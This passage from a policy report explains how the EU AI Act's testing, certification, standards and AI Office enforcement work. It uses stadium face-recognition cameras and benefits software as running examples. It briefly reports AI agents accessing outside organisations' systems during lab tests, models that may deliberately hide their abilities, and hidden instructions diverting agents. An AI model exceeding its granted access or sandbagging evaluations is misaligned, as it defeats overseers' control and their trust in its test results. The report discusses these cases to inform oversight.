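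| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Draft |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Draft |

The risk management draft is one of the more advanced. Its public enquiry in Germany ended on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The committee is also preparing a technical report on assessing impacts on fundamental rights.

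Sources give different publication dates for the first finished standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, whereas European Parliament Research dates it to October. The later date is probably when the Official Journal cited the standard. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, says the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

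Applying EN 18286 will not exempt the camera provider from using a notified body, because that standard covers the duty to have a quality management system. The exemption depends on standards for the Act's product requirements, such as accuracy and data quality. Until a standard like prEN 18281 gets its citation, the provider and the notified body have to agree on their own test of accuracy and defend it if an authority asks.

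### Auditing a company is not testing its product

EN 18286 covers an organisation's procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining AI systems. An auditor reads the procedures, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows them. At the camera provider, the auditor might find that engineers measure errors by group before each release, that a manager signs off the results and that someone investigates every complaint. The company could pass on all these points while selling the cameras in the table, because its engineers would have measured the 12% miss rate correctly and the manager would have signed it off.

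A product test can mislead in the opposite way. A careless company could pass the test with one good version and then ruin the software in the next update because it had kept no record of the training data. The Act's procedure for notified bodies therefore covers both the management system and the technical file.

Buyers should be especially careful with certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which companies could obtain well before EN 18286 existed. The European Commission concluded that following ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in what the management system is for. An organisation may use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with the people the system could harm. An ISO/IEC 42001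 certificate gives a company no presumption of compliance with the Act and contains no error rates.

EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC said in its announcement "changes everything", gives providers a clearer way to meet Article 17, on quality management. But it does not measure how often a football club's cameras are wrong, so the club should ask for the product's test results as well as the certificate.

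### Should a standards committee decide what a right requires?

Many people object in principle to leaving these matters to private bodies. Whether 0.1% is an acceptable rate of false alerts for darker-skinned women is a question about equal treatment, and the engineers on JTC 21 were not elected to answer it. The Weizenbaum Institute's concern about private power in self-assessment applies here too. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, made a more specific complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the committee, and that the public has a right to know whom the experts work for because the EU's Court of Justice treats cited standards as part of EU law.

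The usual reply is that more kinds of people should take part. The European Commission cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence of balance, because the Commission admitted that it had no official statistics on affiliations, and an "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients. The number of experts also matters less than how much time they can spend on the work.

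In a presentation to committee officers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part in writing standards. The national standards bodies hold the votes, and the confederation does not have the 34 experts it would need to place one in each. It can issue a formal opinion on a standard but described this right as having "limited teeth". The EU gives the confederation about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is a small part. EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion from the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society, calls for more funding and easier public access to standards.

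The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them and is working to involve civil society more. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) nevertheless encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The decision doesn't settle whether the Commission should leave such choices to a private committee.

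Another reply is that the Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards are missing or inadequate. This would put a public body in charge, though one with fewer engineers and less experience of building products. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It may have good practical reasons for waiting, since starting again would take time, but the option creates little pressure if nobody prepares to use it.

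The most promising reply is to separate measurement from limits. A committee would specify how to measure false alerts, and a law or public authority would decide how many are acceptable. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the risk management draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Critics fear that the committee will set the limits, but it has not done so. No public authority has either, so the decision falls by default to the provider, who has the most to gain from a generous limit.

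The separation cannot be perfect, because choosing what to measure is partly a moral decision. For example, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the scope of the draft standard on bias includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want, judged by their own specification of the system. A provider that never specified equal false-alert rates could argue that a gap between groups did not count as unwanted bias. The word "includes" leaves room for a broader reading, which the final text would ideally adopt. Public limits would therefore help most for a few uses where errors affect rights directly, such as face recognition and benefits, and civil society would still need to take part when the committee chose the metrics.

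### What a test catalogue adds

Until the standards are ready, testing bodies can use catalogues of what to check that several research groups have published. One of the best known is the *AI Assessment Catalog*, which Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published in German in 2021. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

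The assessor first rates the harm a failure could cause in each dimension as low, medium or high. A low rating needs only a written justification. For medium and high ratings, the assessor analyses the risks, sets targets that are measurable where possible, and collects evidence of what the developer has done to address the risks. This evidence covers the data, the AI component, the software around it and its operation after release. Finally, the assessor considers conflicts between dimensions, for instance if collecting more photographs of a small group would make the cameras fairer but weaken data protection.

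Under the reliability part, the assessor would define the conditions in which the stadium cameras must work, such as rain, floodlights and faces half hidden by scarves, and set a target for each. The assessment would also cover what the cameras do outside those conditions. If fog makes faces unreadable, the software should report that it cannot search, since stewards might otherwise take the lack of an alert to mean that no banned supporter has come.

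A catalogue like this makes an assessor much less likely to forget something important. But the assessor and the developer still set most of the targets, so two testing bodies could follow the same catalogue and reach opposite verdicts on the cameras. Following the catalogue also doesn't give a provider a legal presumption of compliance.

### Testing outside the laboratory

A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before sale. Every member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original date. The provider and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority gives guidance on what the Act requires. A provider that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaching the Act during the programme, but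 it remains liable for any damage.

At the end of a provider's time in a sandbox, the authority writes a report on what the provider did and learned. The report is not a certificate, but notified bodies must take it into account favourably, which should make their own assessment faster. The dates limit its use at first, because a sandbox that opens on the last permitted day leaves four months before the rules for biometric systems apply. That is hardly enough time for a provider to take part, correct faults and obtain a certificate.

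Article 60 lets providers of Annex III systems test them in real conditions outside a sandbox. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to respond. If it does not, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about people.

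Participants must give informed consent before the test, once they know its purpose, its length and how to have a decision reversed. They may leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Law enforcement may test without consent where asking for it would defeat the purpose of the test, but then the test must not harm the people concerned, and the police must delete their data afterwards. After a serious incident, the provider must fix the problem at once or suspend the test until it has or, failing that, end the test. The authority can also order the test stopped.

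The consent rule is right, but it makes the stadium cameras hard to test. The club cannot ask 40,000 people for consent at the turnstiles, so it would need a separate gate for volunteers. People who distrust face recognition, perhaps because it has already misidentified them, would be the least likely to use it. The results could then look better than they would for an ordinary crowd.

The 2026 amendment added Article 60a on real-world testing of products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft, whose own safety laws replace most of the AI Act. The Commission's proposal based these tests on voluntary written agreements between the Commission and interested member states, which would set the conditions. Consent can protect a supporter who volunteers to use a separate gate, but it does little for a pedestrian who meets an experimental car, so the terms of each agreement will matter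 more than the article itself.

After release, the provider must keep collecting data on how the system performs. The logs of the stadium cameras must include the images that led to a match and the names of the people who checked it. The provider can therefore count false alerts if the stewards record what they found. But the cameras log no match when they miss a banned supporter, so to measure misses, the club would have to put a few volunteers on the list and send them through the gates every month.

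Providers must also report serious incidents to the authority, generally within 15 days of learning of them. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that such reports should lead to changes in the tests, as they do in aviation and medicines. Christoph writes mainly about general-purpose models, but the argument applies equally to cameras. If several clubs report that the software confuses siblings, the next test should include siblings. No one has yet built a system that does this routinely for AI.

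### Why good results may not carry over into use

According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current testing methods often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. The report, the work of more than a hundred experts, attributes this to inflated test results or to test conditions that differ from those of use. Results can be inflated when the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data.

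A randomised experiment by Bean and colleagues at Oxford shows how much results can differ between testing a model alone and testing it with users. They gave nearly 1,300 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The language models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full descriptions. People who discussed the same descriptions with the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group without the models. Users left out symptoms, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. A certificate based on the 95% figure would have overstated how well people identified conditions with the models' help. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may well help users more.

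Testing is also difficult because the same input can produce different outputs. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a language model 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server processed the request alongside a varying number of others, which slightly changed the rounding in its calculations. After He changed the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical.

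Reproducibility is therefore partly an engineering choice, and it usually makes the system somewhat slower. If a provider does not make its product reproducible, the tester must run each case many times and set a maximum failure rate. Suppose an assistant handles a particular benefit application correctly 95% of the time. A tester who tries it once will probably record a success, but the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

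Agents add to both problems because they carry out several steps by themselves. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure spoils the result, the whole task succeeds only about 90% of the time. Agents also act through other companies' software. For example, the stadium system might be able to search the cameras, look up a seat in the ticketing database and send a steward there. If the ticketing company renumbers the seats, the agent may send the steward to the wrong person, even though nobody has changed the certified product.

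A useful certificate for an agent would have to list the tools it may use, the permissions it has for each and the actions that need a person's approval. The tester should also feed it wrong or hostile data through those tools, since instructions hidden in a web page or message can divert an agent from its task. Methods for such testing are still new. The *Five-step roadmap* mentions that Korea and Singapore recently jointly tested agents to see whether they leaked data.

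### When an update requires a new assessment

A certificate covers the version that the notified body assessed, but software often changes. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after every substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects its compliance or its purpose. Adding voice recognition or using the system to search for people with unpaid fines would almost certainly count as a substantial modification, while changing the colour of the alert button would not.

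Retraining is the difficult case because it can push one group's false-alert rate above the limit without changing the overall rate. Suppose the provider retrains the software on new footage and the overall rate stays at 0.035%. The rate for darker-skinned women could still have risen from 0.08% to 0.11%, which is above the limit, if the rate in each of the other groups fell by 0.01 percentage points. The only way to know whether the update affects compliance is to repeat the test for every group. Since this means reusing the original test files, the provider should keep them secret from the engineers who train the model, or it will gradually tune the software to those files.

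A system that continues to learn can avoid a full assessment after each change if the provider described the change in advance. For the cameras, the description might state that the provider will retrain the system every three months on footage from the same kind of gate, release the new version only if every group stays within the limits, and return to the old version if false alerts rise in use. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices with AI. Such plans work best when the limits are numbers, because a promise to "maintain performance" would let the provider decide afterwards which changes the notified body had approved.

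Changes can also come from outside the provider. If the system calls a language model on a supplier's servers, the supplier may suddenly replace that model, so the provider should have a contractual right to stay on the tested version until it has tested the new one. A football club can also change the system's results without changing the code. If it moves the cameras to the lower setting because too many banned supporters are getting in, false alerts for darker-skinned women will rise from 0.08% to 0.30%. If the instructions for use rule out that setting, the change may well be a substantial modification. Under Article 25, the club would then take on the provider's duties, including the new assessment.

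## How are general-purpose AI models, and products built on them, checked before release?

The company behind the housing-benefit program might add a large language model that summarises tenants' letters for the caseworker. It would probably rent the model from a much larger firm, whose other customers use it to write software or answer medical questions. The program as a whole can still go through a conformity assessment because it has an intended purpose, but the model has no single purpose to test against. Testers can film volunteers at a stadium gate because they know where the cameras will hang, but they can't put together a similar sample for a model whose customers keep finding new uses for it.

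The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model and give certain information to companies that build on it, with some exceptions for free and open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about twelve days to do that many. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk, and according to one of its help pages, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

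Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for new models. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027.

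Providers test general-purpose models against *risk scenarios* instead of an intended purpose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk it identifies, the provider describes how the harm could happen, for example an unskilled criminal using the model to attack a hospital's network. Testers then measure how much of the attack the model could carry out or make easier. A software company that builds a product on the model to read tenants' letters still has to test how well the model reads them.

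### When the Code of Practice requires outside evaluation

Article 55 requires evaluation but does not require an outsider to do it. The requirement for outside evaluation comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A provider that does not sign must show the AI Office in some other way that it complies with the Act.

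The Code also requires testers to use state-of-the-art *elicitation*, meaning methods that bring out what a model can do, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Testers should give the model the kinds of tools and computing time that a capable attacker would have, and guard against the model deliberately hiding its abilities. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt but has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

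Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safety measures. Without that version, an evaluator may learn that the model refuses a dangerous request but not whether it could fulfil the request if someone bypassed the refusal.

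A provider can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one already shown to comply. This comparison relies partly on benchmark results, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If the benchmarks contain only short questions, the comparison could miss a difference in how the two models behave as agents. The second case is when the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

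In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, written while the Code was still a draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued for something close to the second exception. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They compared relying on internal tests to letting providers write and grade their own exams, and noted that EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. These comparisons are fair as far as conflicts of interest go, but boiler inspectors have an established test and a pressure limit, while evaluators of AI models are still working out what to measure.

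An exception for a shortage of evaluators is therefore reasonable for now, but it gives a provider in a hurry little reason to search hard for one. The provider also normally chooses the evaluator, so the doubts about auditors who depend on their clients apply here.

### What the AI Office can do, and with how many people

No authority has to approve a general-purpose model before its release. The AI Office can investigate models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents from providers. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,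 whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules on access. The Commission can ask for access to the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, up to the full access the provider's own employees have. The request need only be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, whereas a notified body can obtain a trained model only as a last resort. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal the test questions.

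In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed these powers but found gaps in the draft, writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. The main criticism was that the draft judged experts' independence by their formal ties over the previous 12 months, while the EU's medicines agency bars experts who worked for the industry in the past three years. Uuk also wanted longer evaluations for riskier models, published summaries of the findings, protection for companies that complain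 about their model supplier, and explicit access to model versions without safety measures.

The final text addresses some of these objections. Experts must now declare their interests and stay independent throughout their appointment, and the Commission can dismiss those who do not. Providers must also remove any constraints that would materially impede an evaluation. This requirement should cover safety measures that hide what a model can do. But the rules still set no minimum length for evaluations and do not require the Commission to publish the results. The lack of a publication requirement seems more serious, because a company choosing a model for its benefits software would have no official findings to consult.

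The AI Office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports an official count of more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. The figures may differ because the sources counted at different times or in different ways.

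Either figure is small compared with the task. By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). That leaves little more than one member of the unit per company, without counting the work of evaluating models. A panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*) can warn the Office of risks and advise on methods, but most of its members have academic jobs. The July 2026 amendment entitles the Office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it does not by itself fund any new evaluators.

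### Who supervises the finished product

The AI Office supervises models, while national authorities supervise most of the products built on them. Under the amended Article 75, however, the Office alone supervises the product's provider if the same company, or group of companies, provides both the model and the product. The Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model.

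| Product | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| Benefits software built on another firm's model | National authority |
| The same software, sold by the firm that made the model | AI Office |
| An assistant inside a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A medical device with AI, sold by the firm that made the model | National authority |
| AI that controls a power grid, sold by the firm that made the model | National authority |

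The last two rows reflect exceptions for regulated products and critical infrastructure. Other exceptions cover the administration of justice and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

This arrangement makes sense when a fault could lie in either the model or the software around it, because one office can examine both. But the same small office may also have to supervise software for benefits, hiring and schools, where national authorities are likely to know local practice better. Responsibility can still be split, because a city that uses the benefits software remains under its national authority. If that authority suspects the software's provider has broken the law, it can ask the AI Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and a tenant could lose their home in that time.

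The Office is also responsible for any outside conformity assessment of these products, though notified bodies carry it out. Few products will be affected, mainly biometric systems, because regulated products built on a company's own model fall under the exceptions and most other high-risk systems need only internal control. An example would be a tool that infers shoppers' emotions from video, sold by the firm that made the underlying model. The notified body would need codes for both emotion recognition and generative AI. If it did the work badly, the Commission could withdraw the task immediately.

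The AI Office's power to impose daily penalties is clearer for these products than for models. Under the amended Act, it can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day until the company complies. Uuk had pointed out that the Act mentions such penalties for model providers without setting out the grounds or maximum amounts.

### What a company needs from its model supplier

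The software company is responsible for the whole benefits program, including the parts it cannot inspect. Before it can sign the declaration of conformity, it needs several things from the model's provider.

| What the company needs | Why it needs it |
|---|---|
| A fixed version, and notice before it changes | Its test results apply only to the version it tested |
| Known weaknesses, such as languages the model reads badly | It can test those cases and warn caseworkers |
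| Documents on the model and its training data | It has to complete its own technical file |
| Permission and capacity to run thousands of test letters | Errors affecting small groups do not show up in a handful of letters |

Since August 2025, model providers have had to give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limits. This helps, but the required information does not include results from testing the model on tenants' letters, which the provider probably never did.

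Article 25 goes further in two situations. If the company turns someone else's general system, such as an office assistant, into a high-risk product, it becomes the provider of that product, and the original provider must cooperate with it. The European Union amendment of July 2026 made this duty more specific by listing documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A large firm could put that statement in its standard terms, and a customer who ignored it would have to meet all of a provider's duties without the firm's help.

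In the other situation, which is closer to the housing-benefit example, the company builds a rented model into a product that is already high-risk. The company and the supplier must then agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give, and these must be enough for the company to comply fully with the Act. There is no similar opt-out here, although a supplier can still refuse to sell. Soder and Oueslati say the largest AI firms often offer start-ups "take it or leave it" terms. The amendment strengthens the start-up's position by allowing fines for breaches of these duties.

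Suppliers of free, open-source components do not need such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how the developer of a freely downloadable model would sign agreements with thousands of users it does not know. A downloaded model may still suit the software company better, because nobody can change it remotely and the company can test it as often as it likes.

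Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so it applies to benefits software only from 2 December 2027. Until then, the company has to negotiate for any information on its model beyond the basic information, ideally before it builds the product.

### Are tests before release exempt?

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service, so developers can try out ideas without completing paperwork for each one. The exemption became controversial in the summer of 2026, when AI agents gained access to outside organisations' computer systems during testing. OpenAI's agents accessed systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's accessed systems at three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that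 the Commission was looking into both cases.

Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the exemption places such testing outside the Act. The incidents happened during tests, and the text does not remove the exemption when a test goes wrong. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A laboratory test from which an agent unexpectedly escapes does not fit that definition well.

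The other reading is that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research, as people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Article 55 supports this reading because it expressly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Code of Practice also calls for providers to assess risks throughout a model's life.

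The two provisions can be partly reconciled. The test itself may be exempt, but a provider that later sells the model must have dealt properly with the risks that arose during development. On this view, the Commission could penalise a poor risk assessment for a released model but would struggle to act if the model was never released. It would therefore matter whether the models involved were already on sale. Stan reports that the OpenAI models involved included its flagship, Sol. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, an exemption for testing before release would be much harder to invoke.

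The narrower reading would leave a serious gap, because a company's most capable model may be one it has not released. Other laws, including those on computer crime and liability for damage, still apply during research, but they mostly deal with harm after it has happened. Extending the Act to every experiment would go too far, but an amendment could require secure containment and incident reporting only for tests of models above the systemic-risk threshold.

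Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. As of 6 December, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against either company. Stanciuc reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies and that proceedings could begin in December or January. Any fine could reach the EU's Court of Justice, which would have to decide how far the exemption extends.

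### The plan for an EU evaluation capacity

On 7 July 2026 the European Commission presented a plan to strengthen Europe's own ability to test advanced models (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Commission promises a call for proposals to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which should be operating in 2027. It would give the AI Office outside assessments of what models can do and what risks they pose, in cybersecurity and other areas. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre would build a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments. The agency would also help write guidance on how European organisations can get access to the most advanced models.

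This could ease the AI Office's shortage of evaluators and give the EU results that do not come from the developers. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) aims to evaluate frontier AI (the most advanced models) "before it is released". But the plan does not give the new evaluators a right to see every model before release, and it leaves the research exemption unchanged. Early access may therefore depend on a developer's cooperation, at least until the Commission or the courts settle how far Article 92 extends to unreleased models. Developers may well cooperate if the evaluators are skilled and protect confidential information, although a developer that expects a bad result has less reason to give them access.

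## How could Europe organise the testing and certification of AI products?

The evaluation capacity the Commission plans for 2027 will mainly test advanced models. Products such as the stadium cameras and the housing-benefit program need a separate system that provides test methods, testing, certification, supervision of the certifiers, checks on products already on sale, incident reporting, and redress for people who are harmed. These parts depend on one another. For example, if no club reports that the cameras fail in snow, testers will not add snow to their tests, and certifiers will keep approving cameras with the same fault.

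| Function | Who supplies it now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Standards committees, laboratories, universities | Most AI standards are still drafts, and no authority has set limits for errors |
| Testing before sale | Providers, sometimes at EU-funded test sites | Most high-risk systems need no independent test |
| Certification | Notified bodies, for biometrics and some regulated products | Few bodies are ready |
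| Supervision of certifiers | Accreditation bodies and notifying authorities | Some countries appointed their authorities late |
| Checks on products on sale | Market surveillance authorities and the AI Office | They have little capacity to run tests |
| Incident reporting | Providers, who report to those authorities | Nobody routinely turns the reports into new tests |
| Redress | Courts, regulators and complaints offices | People may not know that an AI system affected them |

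Some of the gaps are national. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute could clearly identify the responsible authorities in only nine of the 27 member states, while the situation was partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Austria had not yet appointed a notifying authority, so the Austrian company that wanted to certify the stadium cameras would have had nowhere to apply.

Countries also divide the work differently. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a mid-2025 study, found that draft national plans tended to assign the supervision of certifiers to one office and market surveillance to many. Germany has since chosen to concentrate market surveillance in the Bundesnetzagentur. The TÜV-Verband welcomed this but called for the authority to build its capacity quickly.

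### The bodies Europe can build on

Europe has already invested heavily in places to test AI products, mainly to help developers. The four Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) cover farming and food, health, manufacturing, and cities. Each has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, according to the European Commission, and together they have more than €220 million. A company with a working prototype of a hospital robot can test it at a TEF under realistic conditions, with technical support. The TEFs can also support regulatory sandboxes, but a good test result at a TEF does not certify a product.

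The EU pays half of this money, €110 million over five years, according to the European Commission's *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions* (2023). The programme began in 2023, so its funding could run out around the time the high-risk rules start to apply. A listing by the consultancy Tiko Pro, *Testing GenAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions*, describes an EU call for at least one new facility for generative AI.

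Regulators have received much less. Article 84 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 84*) requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These would test products for market surveillance authorities, develop methods and give independent technical advice. According to the European Commission's *Recital 152*, they are meant to reinforce the member states' capacities. A small country with no face recognition experts could send them the stadium cameras for testing.

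As of early December 2026, there is no public record that the Commission has designated any of these structures. It planned a €1.5 million pilot, which EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* links to them. According to Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, the pilot should deliver a validated set of testing procedures, training material for authorities, and recommendations for permanent facilities. Applications closed in May 2024, and the listing now refers readers to the call's published evaluation results. The pilot's budget is less than 1% of the TEFs' budget, though a pilot is expected to cost less than a full facility.

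France's national laboratory for metrology and testing, LNE, does several of the seven jobs. It belongs to the state and reports to the economy ministry. According to LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2025*, the group has nearly 1,000 staff, 39 accreditations and 5,000 clients, and its subsidiary GMED certifies medical devices. LNE also certifies companies' procedures for developing AI and their ISO/IEC 42001 management systems. Since early 2025, LNE has been part of INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security, which links existing public bodies. INESIA's tasks are to evaluate models, secure the most advanced ones and support regulation (LNE, 2025).

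Combining these jobs lets staff who evaluate models share what they learn with those who test products, but it can also create conflicts of interest. The catalogue of agrifoodTEF, a testing and experimentation facility, includes *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) of ISO/IEC 42001*, a service with documentation from LNE. A developer could get both help with testing and a certificate through the same network. LNE also faces commercial pressure, even though it is state-owned. It increased its commercial revenue by 3% in 2025 and made a gross surplus of €5.9 million, and its strategy to 2030 puts particular emphasis on managing by profit margin.

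Germany's TÜV AI.Lab is a joint venture in which several TÜV companies develop methods for testing AI. These companies employ assessors, who can start using the methods quickly. But the companies also hope to sell the tests, so somebody else should check that the methods are demanding enough. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, sells no certificates and would be better suited to take charge of public test methods. Because the Commission also enforces the AI Act, the Centre would need firm guarantees that it could publish results that embarrassed the Commission.

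### Four ways to divide the work

Europe could leave certification to competing firms, create a central testing agency, connect public laboratories in a network, or combine public test methods with private testing. No one has compared these designs for AI, so the table gives judgments based on how the institutions are set up and on experience in other fields.

| | Competing certifiers | Central EU agency | Network of public laboratories | Public methods, private testing |
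|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak if providers choose and pay | Strong towards companies, less so towards politicians | Fairly strong, unless the laboratories depend on commercial clients | Depends on who assigns the assessor |
| Speed | Fast where there are enough assessors | Slow to set up, then a single queue | Moderate, as some laboratories exist | Moderate, once the methods are ready |
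| Cost | Falls on providers, and hardest on small ones | High fixed cost | High public investment | Shared between public and private budgets |
| Consistency between countries | Weak | Strong | Good if laboratories check one another | Good if the methods are precise |
| Protection of vulnerable people | Only what the rules demand | Can pool data on small groups, but is far from them | Knows local languages and conditions | Can require tests by group everywhere |

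A market of competing certifiers can grow quickly because firms hire when demand rises, and a provider can go to another assessor if one is fully booked. Some firms would probably specialise, for example in speech recognition for people with speech impairments. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes one such market. In 2024 more than 524 companies offered AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI is trustworthy, and the sector employed about 12,500 people. But independent assessors were only a small part of the sector, and the quality of the services was unclear. The roadmap cites research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

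The main problem with a market for certification is that certifiers can be too lenient, as the Gujarat experiment showed for pollution auditors. Certifiers also have no commercial reason to look for harm to small groups unless the rules require it. For example, a provider is unlikely to pay extra to test the benefits program on single parents who do seasonal work when the result could delay its product.

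A central agency would not need to attract clients. It could combine data from all 27 countries to measure errors in groups too small to study in one city. The EU's aviation safety agency already approves aircraft designs for the whole Union and gets much of its budget from fees. But a central agency would become a bottleneck if it had too few staff. The 36 people whom Stan counted in the AI Office's evaluation unit have about 7,200 working days a year between them. At 30 days per system, they could assess 240 products a year if they did nothing else. A mistake in the agency's method would also let the same fault through in every country.

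Public laboratories could divide the work by specialism and accept one another's results. European countries already do this for vaccines, where one state laboratory tests a batch and the others accept its certificate. To keep results consistent, the laboratories could all test the same camera software and investigate any differences in their results. Metrologists are used to such comparisons. For example, LNE's staff recently took part in one on calibrating gas meters with mixtures containing up to 25% hydrogen.

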